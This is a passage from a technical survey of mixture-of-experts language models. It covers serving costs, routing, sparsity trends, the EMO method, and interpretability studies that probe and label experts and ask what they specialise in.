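Oncescu and colleagues approximate the time for one layer as bT + aBk, where b is the time to read one expert's weights, T is the number of experts read, a is the time one expert takes to process one token, B is the number of tokens in the batch and k is the number of experts per token. Current processors calculate much faster than they read memory, so an expert needs to process at least 100 tokens or so before the calculation takes as long as the reading. Since each expert gets a sixteenth of the tokens on average, that requires a batch of about 1,600 tokens.

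With a single request, the server reads only 6 per cent of the experts, so the layer is much faster than an equally large dense one. The server reads almost all the experts when it handles 64 requests, and the speed advantage nearly disappears even though each token still uses only eight experts. The advantage returns in very large batches, when calculation takes most of the time. Reading a prompt has the same effect as a larger batch, because the model processes many of its tokens at once.

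Real routers use some experts more than others, which slows the growth in the number of experts read as batches get larger. *SlimWise* (Park, Jeun and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a later model that picks 8 of 256 experts. The formula predicts that a batch of 64 needs 87 per cent of the experts, but the server read about 75 per cent of the 60 gibibytes of expert weights. At the largest batch size tested, it read nearly all of them. *XShare* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of experts are used at a batch size of 32 and 95 per cent at 64. With batches of up to 256, *FluxMoE* (2026) found nearly 100 per cent in use in GLM-4.5 and over 70 per cent in Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B.

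Engineers can reduce the reading of expert weights by changing the router's choices. In the method of Oncescu and colleagues, each token keeps its few highest-scoring experts and fills its remaining places with experts that other tokens in the batch already need. With batches of 16 requests, this cut the time spent in the expert layers by 39 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 15 per cent in a larger Qwen3 model, without a statistically significant loss of accuracy. But the method makes it harder to trace an answer to particular experts, because the experts that process a token depend on which other requests are in the batch.

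Park and colleagues instead removed half the experts while the model generated text, but kept all of them for reading the prompt, where removing them would save little time. The server then generated up to 1.81 times as many tokens per second with little loss of accuracy. They also found that measuring only accuracy can miss damage. When they removed half the experts at both stages, the median answer on a programming test shrank from 2,300 to 300 tokens, although accuracy fell only modestly. On a mathematics test, the median answer grew from 2,400 to 6,600 tokens, with accuracy close to the original. Keeping the full model for the prompt restored the length of the programming answers, but the mathematics answers were still more than twice their original length. Brief further training reduced the remaining differences.

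### Moving tokens between devices

The largest models do not fit on one processor, so engineers spread the experts over many. Each layer must then send a token's list of numbers to the processors that hold the experts the token uses, and collect the results. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that this traffic grows in proportion to the number of experts each token uses.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an extreme case. It picks 16 of 896 experts for each token in nearly all of its 93 layers. According to the *Kimi K3* model card, the model represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, so sending the full list to 16 experts could mean transmitting about 115,000 numbers per layer. The designers halve this traffic by first compressing the list to 3,584 numbers. The card also lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with weights stored in a 4-bit format. The weights therefore take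 up about 1.4 terabytes, and holding them requires at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Splitting the work among many experts also makes each calculation smaller, and processors handle many small matrix multiplications less efficiently than one large one. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) found in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* that treating the experts' work as one large multiplication can overestimate the processor's efficiency by up to a factor of ten.

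Servers can spread tokens more evenly over processors by storing copies of busy experts on several of them, but this does not always help. *Efficient MoE Serving in the Memory-Bound Regime* (2025) tested a system that increased the number of expert copies by half. The extra copies cut the time for reading prompts by 17 per cent, but raised the number of experts that each batch used during generation by 30 per cent. This made generation slower, because reading weights takes up most of the time at that stage.

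### How sparse current models are

Designers have nevertheless kept adding experts. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when Moonshot released it in July 2026. Alibaba had by then announced Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. The table compares recent open models with Qwen3-30B-A3B, using figures for the recent models from the technical reports *Kimi K3* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), *K2-Horizon* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026).

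| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 | 16 | 2.9% |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 375 | 23 | 6.1% |
| Motif 3 | 314 | 13.2 | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 | 3.3 | 10.8% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, combines two forms of conditional computation. It selects 6 of 384 experts in each mixture layer, as *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026) describes, and most prompt tokens skip most of the work in the upper half of the layers. As a result, it uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating text. The total in the table excludes a separate 196-billion-parameter memory that the model uses sparingly. Before its final stages of training, the model was about as good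 at knowledge, reasoning and coding as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has about three times as many parameters. DeepSeek attributes part of this performance to better training data, so a model's size is only a rough guide to its ability.

Earlier research suggested that adding experts would stop helping much sooner. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which the benefits fell sharply beyond 256 experts. Kimi K2, the predecessor of Kimi K3, already had 384, and its developers reported gains from greater sparsity with the active parameters held fixed, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). Moonshot AI estimates that Kimi K3 uses training computation about 2.5 times more efficiently than Kimi K2. That figure also reflects changes to attention, training methods and data,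 so it does not measure the effect of sparsity alone.

Sarkar and colleagues isolated that effect by training mixtures of many sizes, with up to 79 billion parameters in total, and fitting a formula that predicts the loss. They define sparsity as the share of parameters that a token does not use, S = 1 − (active / total), and count training operations as

C = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

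For the same C, a sparser model can have more total parameters. For example, with 1 billion active parameters and 100 billion training tokens, their formula gives a loss of about 1.79 for a model with 10 billion parameters and 1.77 for one with 20 billion. Both figures assume experts a quarter as wide as the dense layer they replace. At every budget they examined, the predicted loss kept falling as models became sparser, up to the sparsest in their data, which left about 98 per cent of their parameters unused on each token.

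Fixing the hardware and time available, instead of the number of operations, changed the result. In an example with four servers running for five days, models with a sparsity above 0.96 ran too inefficiently to complete the planned training. The best choice was a less sparse model, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest one. Training runs with up to 250 billion parameters confirmed that the ranking of models changes when hardware efficiency is taken into account. The best sparsity therefore depends on the cluster.

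### Keeping only part of a model in memory

A server that handled only one kind of task could save memory by loading only the experts that task needs. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models are poorly suited to this, because the tokens of a single document use experts from all over the model. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced EMO, a training method intended to change that. It relies only on the fact that the tokens of a document usually concern the same subject, so it needs no subject labels.

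For each training document, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a pool size d at random between 8, the number of experts each token uses, and the number of experts available to the router.
2. Average the router's weights over all the tokens in the document, and put the d experts with the highest averages into the pool.
3. Let each token pick its experts from that pool only, after rescaling the router's weights so that those in the pool add up to one.

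Choosing the pool size at random prevents the model from adapting to one particular number of experts. When Wang and colleagues always used pools of 32, the full model scored 33.6 per cent on MMLU, versus 38.1 per cent with random sizes. They also applied the load-balancing loss across many documents at once, because balancing over only a few documents conflicts with the pools and made training unstable.

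An EMO model and a standard mixture were each trained on 1 trillion tokens, followed by a shorter final stage. Both had 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and 128 experts per layer, including one that ran on every token. Preparing a model for a subject such as physics meant running example questions through it, averaging the weights the router gave each expert, and keeping the highest-ranked experts in each layer. A single example was enough if it included a few worked questions.

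EMO lost about 1 percentage point on average across the subjects of MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro, when it kept 25 per cent of its experts, and about 3 points when it kept 12.5 per cent. The standard mixture lost about 10 and 15 points respectively. On MMLU alone, EMO scored 42.8 per cent with all its experts, 41.4 with 32, 39.9 with 16 and 36.1 with 8. Random guessing gives 25 per cent, so EMO lost about a sixth of its lead over guessing when it dropped to 16 experts. A loss of 15 points would leave the standard mixture, which started at 42.4 per cent, close to guessing.

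Wang and colleagues describe the full EMO model as matching the standard one, but it scored slightly lower on four of their five groups of tests:

| Tests | Standard mixture | EMO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | −0.8 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 | −1.8 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | +0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 | −1.9 |

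EMO was also behind on the same four groups in smaller runs trained on 130 billion tokens. This suggests that restricting the experts does reduce performance slightly, although each comparison involves only one model of each kind.

The method works best when the task is narrow, so a general assistant would still need most of the experts in memory. In the smaller runs, a set of 32 EMO experts did at least as well as a 32-expert mixture trained from scratch, except on the miscellaneous questions that MMLU groups under "other", where it did worse. Wang and colleagues left that category out of their averages because it does not represent a single subject.

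ModuleFormer (2023), an earlier system with a similar aim, was trained to maximise the mutual information between tokens and experts. Its developers compared it only with dense models. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce it, it did no better than a standard mixture of experts and got much worse with less than 40 per cent of its experts. Wang and colleagues developed a competing method, but they note that their results agree with ModuleFormer's published ones.

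Part of the benefit is available without training a new model from scratch. Wang and colleagues took the standard mixture-of-experts model and used document pools only for the last 50 billion tokens of training. With 32 experts, it scored 38.8 per cent on MMLU, compared with 41.4 per cent for the model that used pools throughout.

The savings in computation don't depend on what the experts have learned. If a fixed random rule assigned each token to eight experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B would still use only about 3.3 billion parameters per token, though its predictions would probably be worse. Leaving experts out of memory also requires inputs on the same subject to rely on the same small group of experts. Even so, Wang and colleagues chose those groups by averaging router weights, without needing to know what any of the experts did.

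## Whether experts are easier to read than dense layers

Researchers expect experts to be easier to read than dense layers because routing should reduce superposition. The argument has four steps, and each rests on an assumption that may be false:

1. Features that rarely occur together can share neurons at little cost, so a dense layer makes them share. This assumes that most features are rare and that the layer is short of neurons.
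2. A router narrows the range of inputs that reach each expert. This assumes that the router groups inputs by their features. If it divided them arbitrarily, every expert would need the same features as a dense layer.
3. Each expert therefore has fewer features to store and less need to make them share neurons. This assumes that an expert has more neurons per feature than the dense layer. An expert with a tenth of the neurons and a tenth of the features is just as crowded.
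4. Less sharing leaves each neuron with a single concept. This assumes that features line up with neurons. Two features at right angles do not interfere with each other, but both can still involve the same two neurons.

Conditional computation makes the third assumption more plausible, because it lets a mixture have more neurons for the same amount of computation. Even when the experts are as crowded as a dense layer, routing may discourage sharing, because it makes features less rare within an expert. Suppose a feature occurs on 1 per cent of tokens and the router sends all of these to an expert that handles 10 per cent of tokens. The feature then occurs on a tenth of that expert's tokens, so it collides with the expert's other features more often and sharing does more harm. Making features more common did reduce sharing in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, but the network then dropped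 some features altogether.

### The argument in a toy model

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, added a router and experts to that toy network. Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The router sends the input x to k experts. Each expert compresses x into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and then approximates the original as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared error of the experts' blended output.

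The column of W that belongs to a feature has a length of about 1 if the expert stores the feature fully and 0 if it ignores it. Adding up the squared lengths therefore gives a rough count of stored features, written ‖W‖². Dividing by m gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 indicates superposition. For a mixture, the formula is

(1/k) Σ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

where Wᵉ belongs to expert e and pₑ is the router's average weight for that expert.

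The main comparison used 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense network kept all 20 dimensions together, while the mixtures split them among 4 experts with 5 dimensions each, 10 with 2, or 20 with 1. The mixtures used 1, 2 or 5 experts per input. The dense network stored the most features per dimension. The mixtures stayed closer to one feature per dimension, and they stored fewer per dimension as the number of experts rose.

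Part of that fall may come from the formula. Chaudhari and colleagues describe pₑ as an average of weights that add up to one. If so, the sum is already an average over the experts, and dividing by k lowers it again. Experts that each stored two features per dimension would score only 0.4 with k = 5. This problem does not affect the comparison between the dense network and the four-expert mixture, because that mixture has k = 1.

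However, the dense network had a lower error than the mixtures at every level of sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. This conflicts with the paper's suggestion that routing could make models more interpretable without sacrificing performance. Features interfered less in the mixtures partly because the mixtures stored fewer of them.

In a second set of tests, each expert had as many dimensions as the whole dense network, which is closer to how engineers use mixtures. These networks had only two or three features. As the importance or rarity of one feature changed, the dense network switched abruptly between ignoring it, giving it its own dimension, and making it share one with other features. With two or three experts, the change was mostly gradual, and at least one expert usually stored the feature with much less interference than the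 dense network did.

Even in this simple setting, most experts stored few or no features cleanly, meaning without interference. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 mixture-of-experts models on 100 features, with ten experts per model and ten dimensions per expert. When training started from ordinary random weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts stored no feature cleanly, 387 stored one and 152 stored two or more. The router tended to send inputs to experts that stored their features cleanly. An expert with one clean feature received about 10 per cent of all inputs, 18 per cent of those containing that feature, and 67 per cent of those containing only that feature.

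The features in these experiments are independent, so the results probably understate what a router can do. In real text, features such as Korean characters and Korean grammar occur together, so one routing decision can separate out a whole group of them. The toy network also reconstructs its input instead of predicting text as real models do, and it has no attention. The experiments show that the mechanism can work, but they do not measure how strong the effect is in a language model.

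### Looking for single-concept neurons

Herbst and colleagues looked for the effect in working language models, using a method called k-sparse probing that they took from earlier work on dense models. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to detect a concept from a network's activations, and a k-sparse probe may use only k neurons. For a concept such as "this token is part of a comment in computer code", the method works as follows:

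1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of them with the concept and half without.
2. Run the model and record the activation hⱼ of each neuron j. For an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sent to it.
3. Compute aⱼ = |E[hⱼ | y = 1] − E[hⱼ | y = 0]|, the difference between the neuron's average activation with the concept (y = 1) and without it (y = 0). Select the k neurons with the largest differences.
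4. Train the probe on those neurons using three quarters of the tokens, and test it on the rest.
5. Repeat this for every expert in every layer, or for every layer of a dense model, and report the best result.

The reported score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right and recall R is the share of true cases it finds. If a probe with k = 1 scores nearly as well as one with k = 64, a single neuron carries most of the information about the concept. If the score rises steeply with k, the model spreads the concept over many neurons.

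The study covered 12 models, half of them mixtures, and 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX documents, 20 elements of computer code and 10 simple properties of text such as "contains a digit". The probes used 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Herbst and colleagues compared mixtures with dense models that had a similar number of active parameters. The mixtures scored higher on nearly every concept, and their advantage was greatest with a single neuron, where they often scored nearly perfectly. Their scores also varied less between concepts, while the dense models represented some concepts poorly.

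A mixture has many more parameters in total than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, so size could explain the difference. To check this, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token, with the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion. OLMoE still scored higher. They concluded that sparse routing, more than capacity, makes neurons less polysemantic.

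They also found that scores rose as models used a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral-8x7B, the least sparse of the mixtures, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B. But the differences are small in absolute terms. Average scores lie between roughly 0.9 and 1 at every level of sparsity in the graphs in the conference version by Herbst and colleagues.

### How much could come from selection

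The procedure gives mixtures several advantages that have nothing to do with how cleanly they store concepts. One is the number of candidates. The best result for a dense model is the best of a few dozen layers, while for a mixture it is the best of hundreds or thousands of experts:

| Mixture | Share of experts used | Experts to choose from | Dense model compared | Layers to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
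| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | Pythia-12b | 36 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | OLMo-1B | 16 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 6% | about 3,000 | Llama-3.2-3B | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | 6,144 | Qwen3-4B | 36 |

The sparsest mixtures also have the most experts, so the trend with sparsity could also come from having more candidates to choose from. The comparison with OLMo-7B has the same problem. It matches the number of parameters, but OLMoE has about 1.05 million neurons in its experts and OLMo-7B has about 350,000 in its feed-forward layers, so a search for one good neuron covers about three times as many in OLMoE.

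Choosing the best of many probes also exaggerates scores when each test is small. With even routing, an OLMoE expert receives an eighth of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves about 156 for testing, while a dense layer has 1,250. If every probe in both models had a true accuracy of 0.85, chance alone would raise the best score to about 0.94 among 1,024 independent experts and about 0.87 among OLMo-7B's 32 layers. Real experts are neither independent nor equally good, so these figures only indicate how large the effect could be. Herbst and colleagues tested the probes on tokens not used to train them, but they do not describe a separate set of tokens for scoring the winning expert.

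Another difficulty is that the tokens are evenly balanced before the filter in the second step, but the paper mentions no rebalancing afterwards. If the router sends an expert mostly LaTeX, for example, 95 per cent of its remaining tokens might have the concept "mathematics". A probe that always answered yes would then have an F1 score of 0.97 without using any neuron. That score would come from the router's sorting, much as in the earlier example where the router does all the classifying and the experts give fixed answers. The filter can also lower scores, because tokens that reach the same expert tend to be alike and may be harder to tell apart. Without a control, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

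A perfect score with one neuron shows that the neuron detects the concept, but that neuron may also respond to other concepts. For example, a neuron that fires for both LaTeX and Korean would pass a test for LaTeX if few of the non-LaTeX tokens were Korean.

Herbst and colleagues ran controls that make total parameter count and choice of layer unlikely explanations, but they did not run several that would test selection directly. Researchers could choose the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, and balance the tokens again after routing. They could also divide each dense layer into as many random groups of neurons as the mixture has experts, then probe these groups on the same filtered tokens. Until someone runs these controls, the probing results fit the superposition argument but do not establish it, especially since Cammarata's audit found neurons in mixtures and dense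 models about equally readable.

### Describing whole experts

If the neurons in an expert are fairly clean and its inputs are related, the expert as a whole might have a function that can be described in a sentence. Herbst and colleagues tested this on all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B, roughly 1,100 in total.

They first had to find text on which each expert was active. They measured activity as gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖, the router's weight for the expert multiplied by the length of its output vector, because the router can select an expert that adds almost nothing to the residual stream. They split two million tokens into 32-token snippets and kept the 40 with the highest peak value for each expert. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read 20 of these, along with the tokens that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence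 label. The same model then received only the label and 20 new snippets, ten from this expert and ten from others in the same layer, and judged which snippets fitted the label.

Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. Some failures came from the labelling, not the expert. For example, one OLMoE expert promotes verbs after words such as "to" or "can", but its label covered only verbs of achievement because a few striking examples contained words like "prevail". The judge then rejected nine of the ten correct snippets, which gave a score of 0.18.

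Even high-scoring labels describe an expert's strongest responses and may not describe its usual behavior well. The 40 snippets are fewer than one in a thousand of those searched, while an average OLMoE expert processes an eighth of all tokens. The study also reports no labels for dense layers or random groups of neurons, so it doesn't show that experts are easier to describe than other parts of a network.

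Herbst and colleagues next asked whether the labels predict what an expert adds to the model's output. They used direct logit attribution, which relies on the residual stream being a sum. At the end of the model, each token in the vocabulary has a direction w, and the match between that direction and the final residual stream gives the token's logit, its score before the softmax. The model rescales the residual stream just before this step. If one treats the rescaling as fixed, each logit splits into separate contributions:

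contribution of an expert to token t = ṽ · wₜ

Here ṽ is the expert's weighted output after the rescaling. A positive value means that the expert directly raised the score of token t.

They picked ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had Gemini write 20 test cases for each expert, using only its label. In one test case, "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should act on the second "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors in its layer, and it often ranked first. On 80 per cent of prompts written for other experts, the router did not select it.

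Both figures need a baseline. OLMoE runs eight of its 64 experts per token and the other 56 contribute zero, so a selected expert ranks among the top eight contributors unless it lowers the target word's score. If the router used all experts equally, it would omit any given expert 87.5 per cent of the time, so an expert's absence from 80 per cent of the control prompts is not evidence of specialisation. The stronger evidence is that the router consistently selected the right expert on the matching prompts, which shows that the labels predict routing.

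The paper calls this a causal test, but it did not involve changing the model. Direct logit attribution leaves out an expert's effects through later layers, an omission that matters most for the experts in layer 4 of the model's 16. It also can't show whether other experts would make up for a missing one. A direct test would remove the expert and measure the change in the prediction. Herbst and colleagues recommend such removals before anyone relies on a label.

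### Networks built to be readable

Some researchers have instead changed the architecture to make its parts easier to read. *A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures* describes the aim as a large pool of small units, each with roughly one meaning. The model would then have from the start the kind of units that sparse autoencoders are used to look for after training.

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, gave every layer 262,144 experts. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so the layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and each of the 512 × 512 pairings counts as an expert:

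Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to the first half, Vⱼ and cⱼ to the second, and σ is the function that turns each neuron's input into its activation. The router scores the halves separately and multiplies the two scores. A second version splits each expert lengthwise and performs better. Sharing the calculations between so many experts requires running all the first halves on every token, so Monet loses the main computational saving of a mixture of experts.

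Monet also loses a little accuracy. Park, Ahn and colleagues trained Monet models with 0.85, 1.4 and 4.1 billion parameters and compared them with slightly smaller dense models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. On average over eight tests, the better version of Monet scored 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points lower than the dense models.

The main evidence that Monet's experts are separate comes from removing them. Park, Ahn and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if the router chose it at least twice as often there as in any other subject, then deleted all the experts for one subject at a time. Accuracy on the matching MMLU questions fell by 5.5 points for chemistry and 4.7 for biology, but by only 0.8 for law. Accuracy on other subjects mostly changed by less than 2 points. At this size Monet scores only about 10 points above guessing on MMLU, which limits how far its accuracy could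 fall.

A version of Monet trained on computer code gave clearer results. Deleting the experts for a programming language cut the share of problems that the model solved in that language within 100 attempts by 9 points for JavaScript and 31 for Python, while other languages lost between 0.6 and 1.8 points on average. The OLMoE study lacks removals of this kind. They show that Monet stores some knowledge separately, though an engineer can use routing statistics to choose which experts to delete without understanding any of them.

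In OLMoE, no expert met the same standard for belonging to a subject. This can still be consistent with the labels discussed above, since an expert can have a narrow task that occurs in many subjects. *Research log Monet PEER sparse experts* describes later small-scale experiments that group tiny experts into larger pools. The pools separated clearly by topic, again with a small loss in performance.

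In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) observed that a mixture is equivalent to one very wide layer in which most neurons are off. If the experts have activations z₁, z₂, … and the router gives them weights ω₁, ω₂, …, the wide layer has activations (ω₁z₁, ω₂z₂, …), and every expert with zero weight contributes only zeros. Their design, MoE-X, makes this layer sparser in two ways. It uses ReLU, so neurons with negative input output zero, and its router favours the experts expected to have the fewest active neurons. The router estimates the number of active neurons in each expert as D·Φ(μ/σ), which avoids the computation of running every expert to count them. Here D is the number of neurons in the expert, μ and σ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of their inputs, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls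 below x.

They trained small models on written records of chess games, because the position on the board provides known concepts to look for. Coverage is the F1 score of the best single neuron for each property of the position, averaged over the properties. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the position.

| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
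| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, first version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, second version | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Standard mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Yang and colleagues scored all the experts' neurons together, without restricting each expert to the tokens it received, so the standard mixture's result helps in judging the probing study. The mixture still scored higher than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. But its layer had 16,384 neurons and the dense model's had 4,096, and width alone raises these scores. In a preliminary experiment, a dense model with 8,192 neurons had a coverage of 0.53, higher than any model in the table, although other training settings may have differed.

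Monet scored lower than the dense model. Yang and colleagues suggest that its experts cannot specialise independently because they share halves with one another. Yang's team was testing a competing design at small scale, but the result shows that having many experts is not enough to make neurons readable.

Nearly all of MoE-X's advantage over the standard mixture came from ReLU. Adding ReLU alone raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829, and adding the new router brought it to 0.840. ReLU cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. But switching a dense model to ReLU lowered both scores, so sparser activations do not always make a network easier to read.

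On ordinary text, Yang and colleagues had a language model describe what activates a neuron and then predict from the description which passages would activate it. The descriptions of MoE-X's neurons were about as accurate as those of sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2, a dense model, and more accurate in the larger version. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstructions raised its perplexity on web text from 22.8 to 31.6. MoE-X needs no such replacement, though its smaller version had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for a standard mixture of the same size. The larger version had a perplexity of 14.8, slightly better than its standard counterpart's 15.4.

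## What the experts of language models specialise in

Researchers have given at least five accounts of what an expert in a language model specialises in. Each account tends to go with its own kind of measurement.

| Answer | Example | Usual measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Subject areas | An expert for medical text | How often the router selects the expert on texts about each subject |
| Word-level patterns | An expert for tokens that follow "up" or "we" | Which tokens the expert receives |
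| Fine-grained operations | An expert that closes brackets in LaTeX | What the expert adds to the model's output |
| Bundles of unrelated features | An expert for C++ directives and for spices | Which features predict that the router will select the expert |
| No human category | An expert for tokens with similar internal representations | Whether similar representations lead to the same experts |

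The word-level example is an OLMoE expert that Herbst and colleagues list among their failed labels.

### Counting which texts select an expert

The simplest way to see what experts specialise in is to run texts on different subjects through a model and count how often the router selects each expert. Early studies, including one by Mixtral's developers, found almost no link between experts and subjects, but some link between experts and individual tokens. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) traced this partly to the load-balancing loss. Most training software calculated this loss separately for batches of only a few sequences, which were often all on one subject.

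Qiu and colleagues instead pooled the counts over as many as 512 sequences. With small batches, experts' shares of the tokens hardly differed between subjects, and no expert received more than 15 per cent of the tokens in code or mathematics. With pooled counts, many experts received over 20 per cent of the mathematics tokens. Pooling also lowered perplexity from 8.17 to 8.04 in a model with 3.4 billion parameters. Perplexity was still 8.04 when they counted only a random sample of the pooled tokens, no larger than a small batch, so the benefit came from the variety of the text, not the number of tokens. This agrees with Falke and colleagues' tests on eight languages.

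The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar effect in a model that balances its experts by adjusting the router's scores directly, without a penalty. Its experts differed more between three kinds of text than those of a model trained with the usual loss. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 uses the pooled form of the loss. Whether experts specialise in subjects therefore depends partly on training, and a finding about Mixtral may not hold for Qwen3.

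*DBES* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) is a benchmark for comparing how much models' experts specialise by domain, with nine sets of questions from seven domains, including law, medicine and code. One of its measures, domain isolation, is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the experts' shares of tokens in one domain and in the others. It is 0 if every domain uses the experts in the same proportions and 1 if no two domains share an expert. Three Qwen3 models scored between 0.37 and 0.64, DeepSeek-R1 between 0.22 and 0.40, and GLM-4.6 between 0.26 and 0.42. Balancing cannot fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek-R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3, whose balancing method also allows experts to specialise by subject.

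The question sets in DBES differ in format as well as subject, and format also affects which parts of a model are active. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons that contributed most on various kinds of text. These sets of neurons overlapped by 61 to 67 per cent on average for two samples with the same content and format, but by only 35 per cent for multiple-choice questions and written answers with the same kind of content. A high isolation score could therefore mean that an expert handles multiple-choice questions rather than medicine.

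Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about three models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B. They sorted the subjects of MMLU into nine domains, listed the experts with the highest average router weights in each, and compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of eight experts that share seven have a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78. The similarity averaged about 0.87 across domains in all three models. They call the shared experts a "standing committee" and suggest that it handles syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts supply knowledge of particular subjects.

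However, they recorded the router's weights at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same words, such as "Answer:", whatever the subject. Much of the agreement could come from that shared ending, and a chemistry expert might have been active several words earlier.

Changing the router's choices gives more direct evidence than counting them. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, looked for a mathematics expert in each of ten models. They scored each expert by how often it was active on mathematics questions and how strongly it favoured the tokens that most affected the model's predictions. They then tripled the router's weight for the top-scoring expert. All ten models improved, by 3 to 45 per cent, when tested on a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. But they compared each altered model only with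 the original, so the test does not show whether tripling the weight of some other expert would also have helped. Even if only this expert helps, it may have functions besides mathematics.

### Bundles of unrelated features

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, October 2026) argues that most experts handle several unrelated kinds of content. Text contains far more kinds of content than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many. These could be related, such as diseases, drugs and anatomy, or unrelated. The paper gives two reasons to expect unrelated kinds.

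- Interference. Diseases and drugs often appear in the same sentence, while diseases and electronic components rarely do. An expert can therefore store diseases and components in the same neurons with little interference, and the router benefits from sending both to it.
- Load balancing. When balancing over only a few sequences splits each subject among many experts, each expert ends up with pieces of many subjects.

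The interference argument is in some tension with the hope that routing reduces superposition. If the router gives an expert features that rarely occur together, training puts less pressure on the expert to represent them separately, and its neurons may stay polysemantic.

Whether the load-balancing argument applies to a model depends on how the model was trained. OLMoE's training batches held about 4 million tokens, or roughly a thousand sequences on many subjects. The argument applies to OLMoE only if the load-balancing loss was computed over much smaller groups of tokens than a full batch.

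To test the idea, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split activations into features. They studied OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, four of which process each token. The test had four steps:

1. For each expert, find the 20 features that best predict whether the router will select it.
2. Have a language model describe each feature from the passages that activate it most.
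3. Sort the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.
4. Count how many clusters the expert's 20 features fall into.

An expert with a single narrow subject would score 1. If the features fell at random into 50 clusters of equal size, the expected score would be 50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰), or about 16.6. Experts averaged 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, measured in one late layer of each model.

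The result rules out experts that specialise in one narrow subject, but it is weaker evidence against experts that specialise in a broad one. With 50 clusters, a subject such as computing could easily cover several, so an expert in computing would score well above 1. The figure for chance is also too high if the clusters differ in size. For example, if five clusters held 60 per cent of the features, random assignment would give about 12, close to the measured values. Shuffling the real features among the experts would give a fairer baseline.

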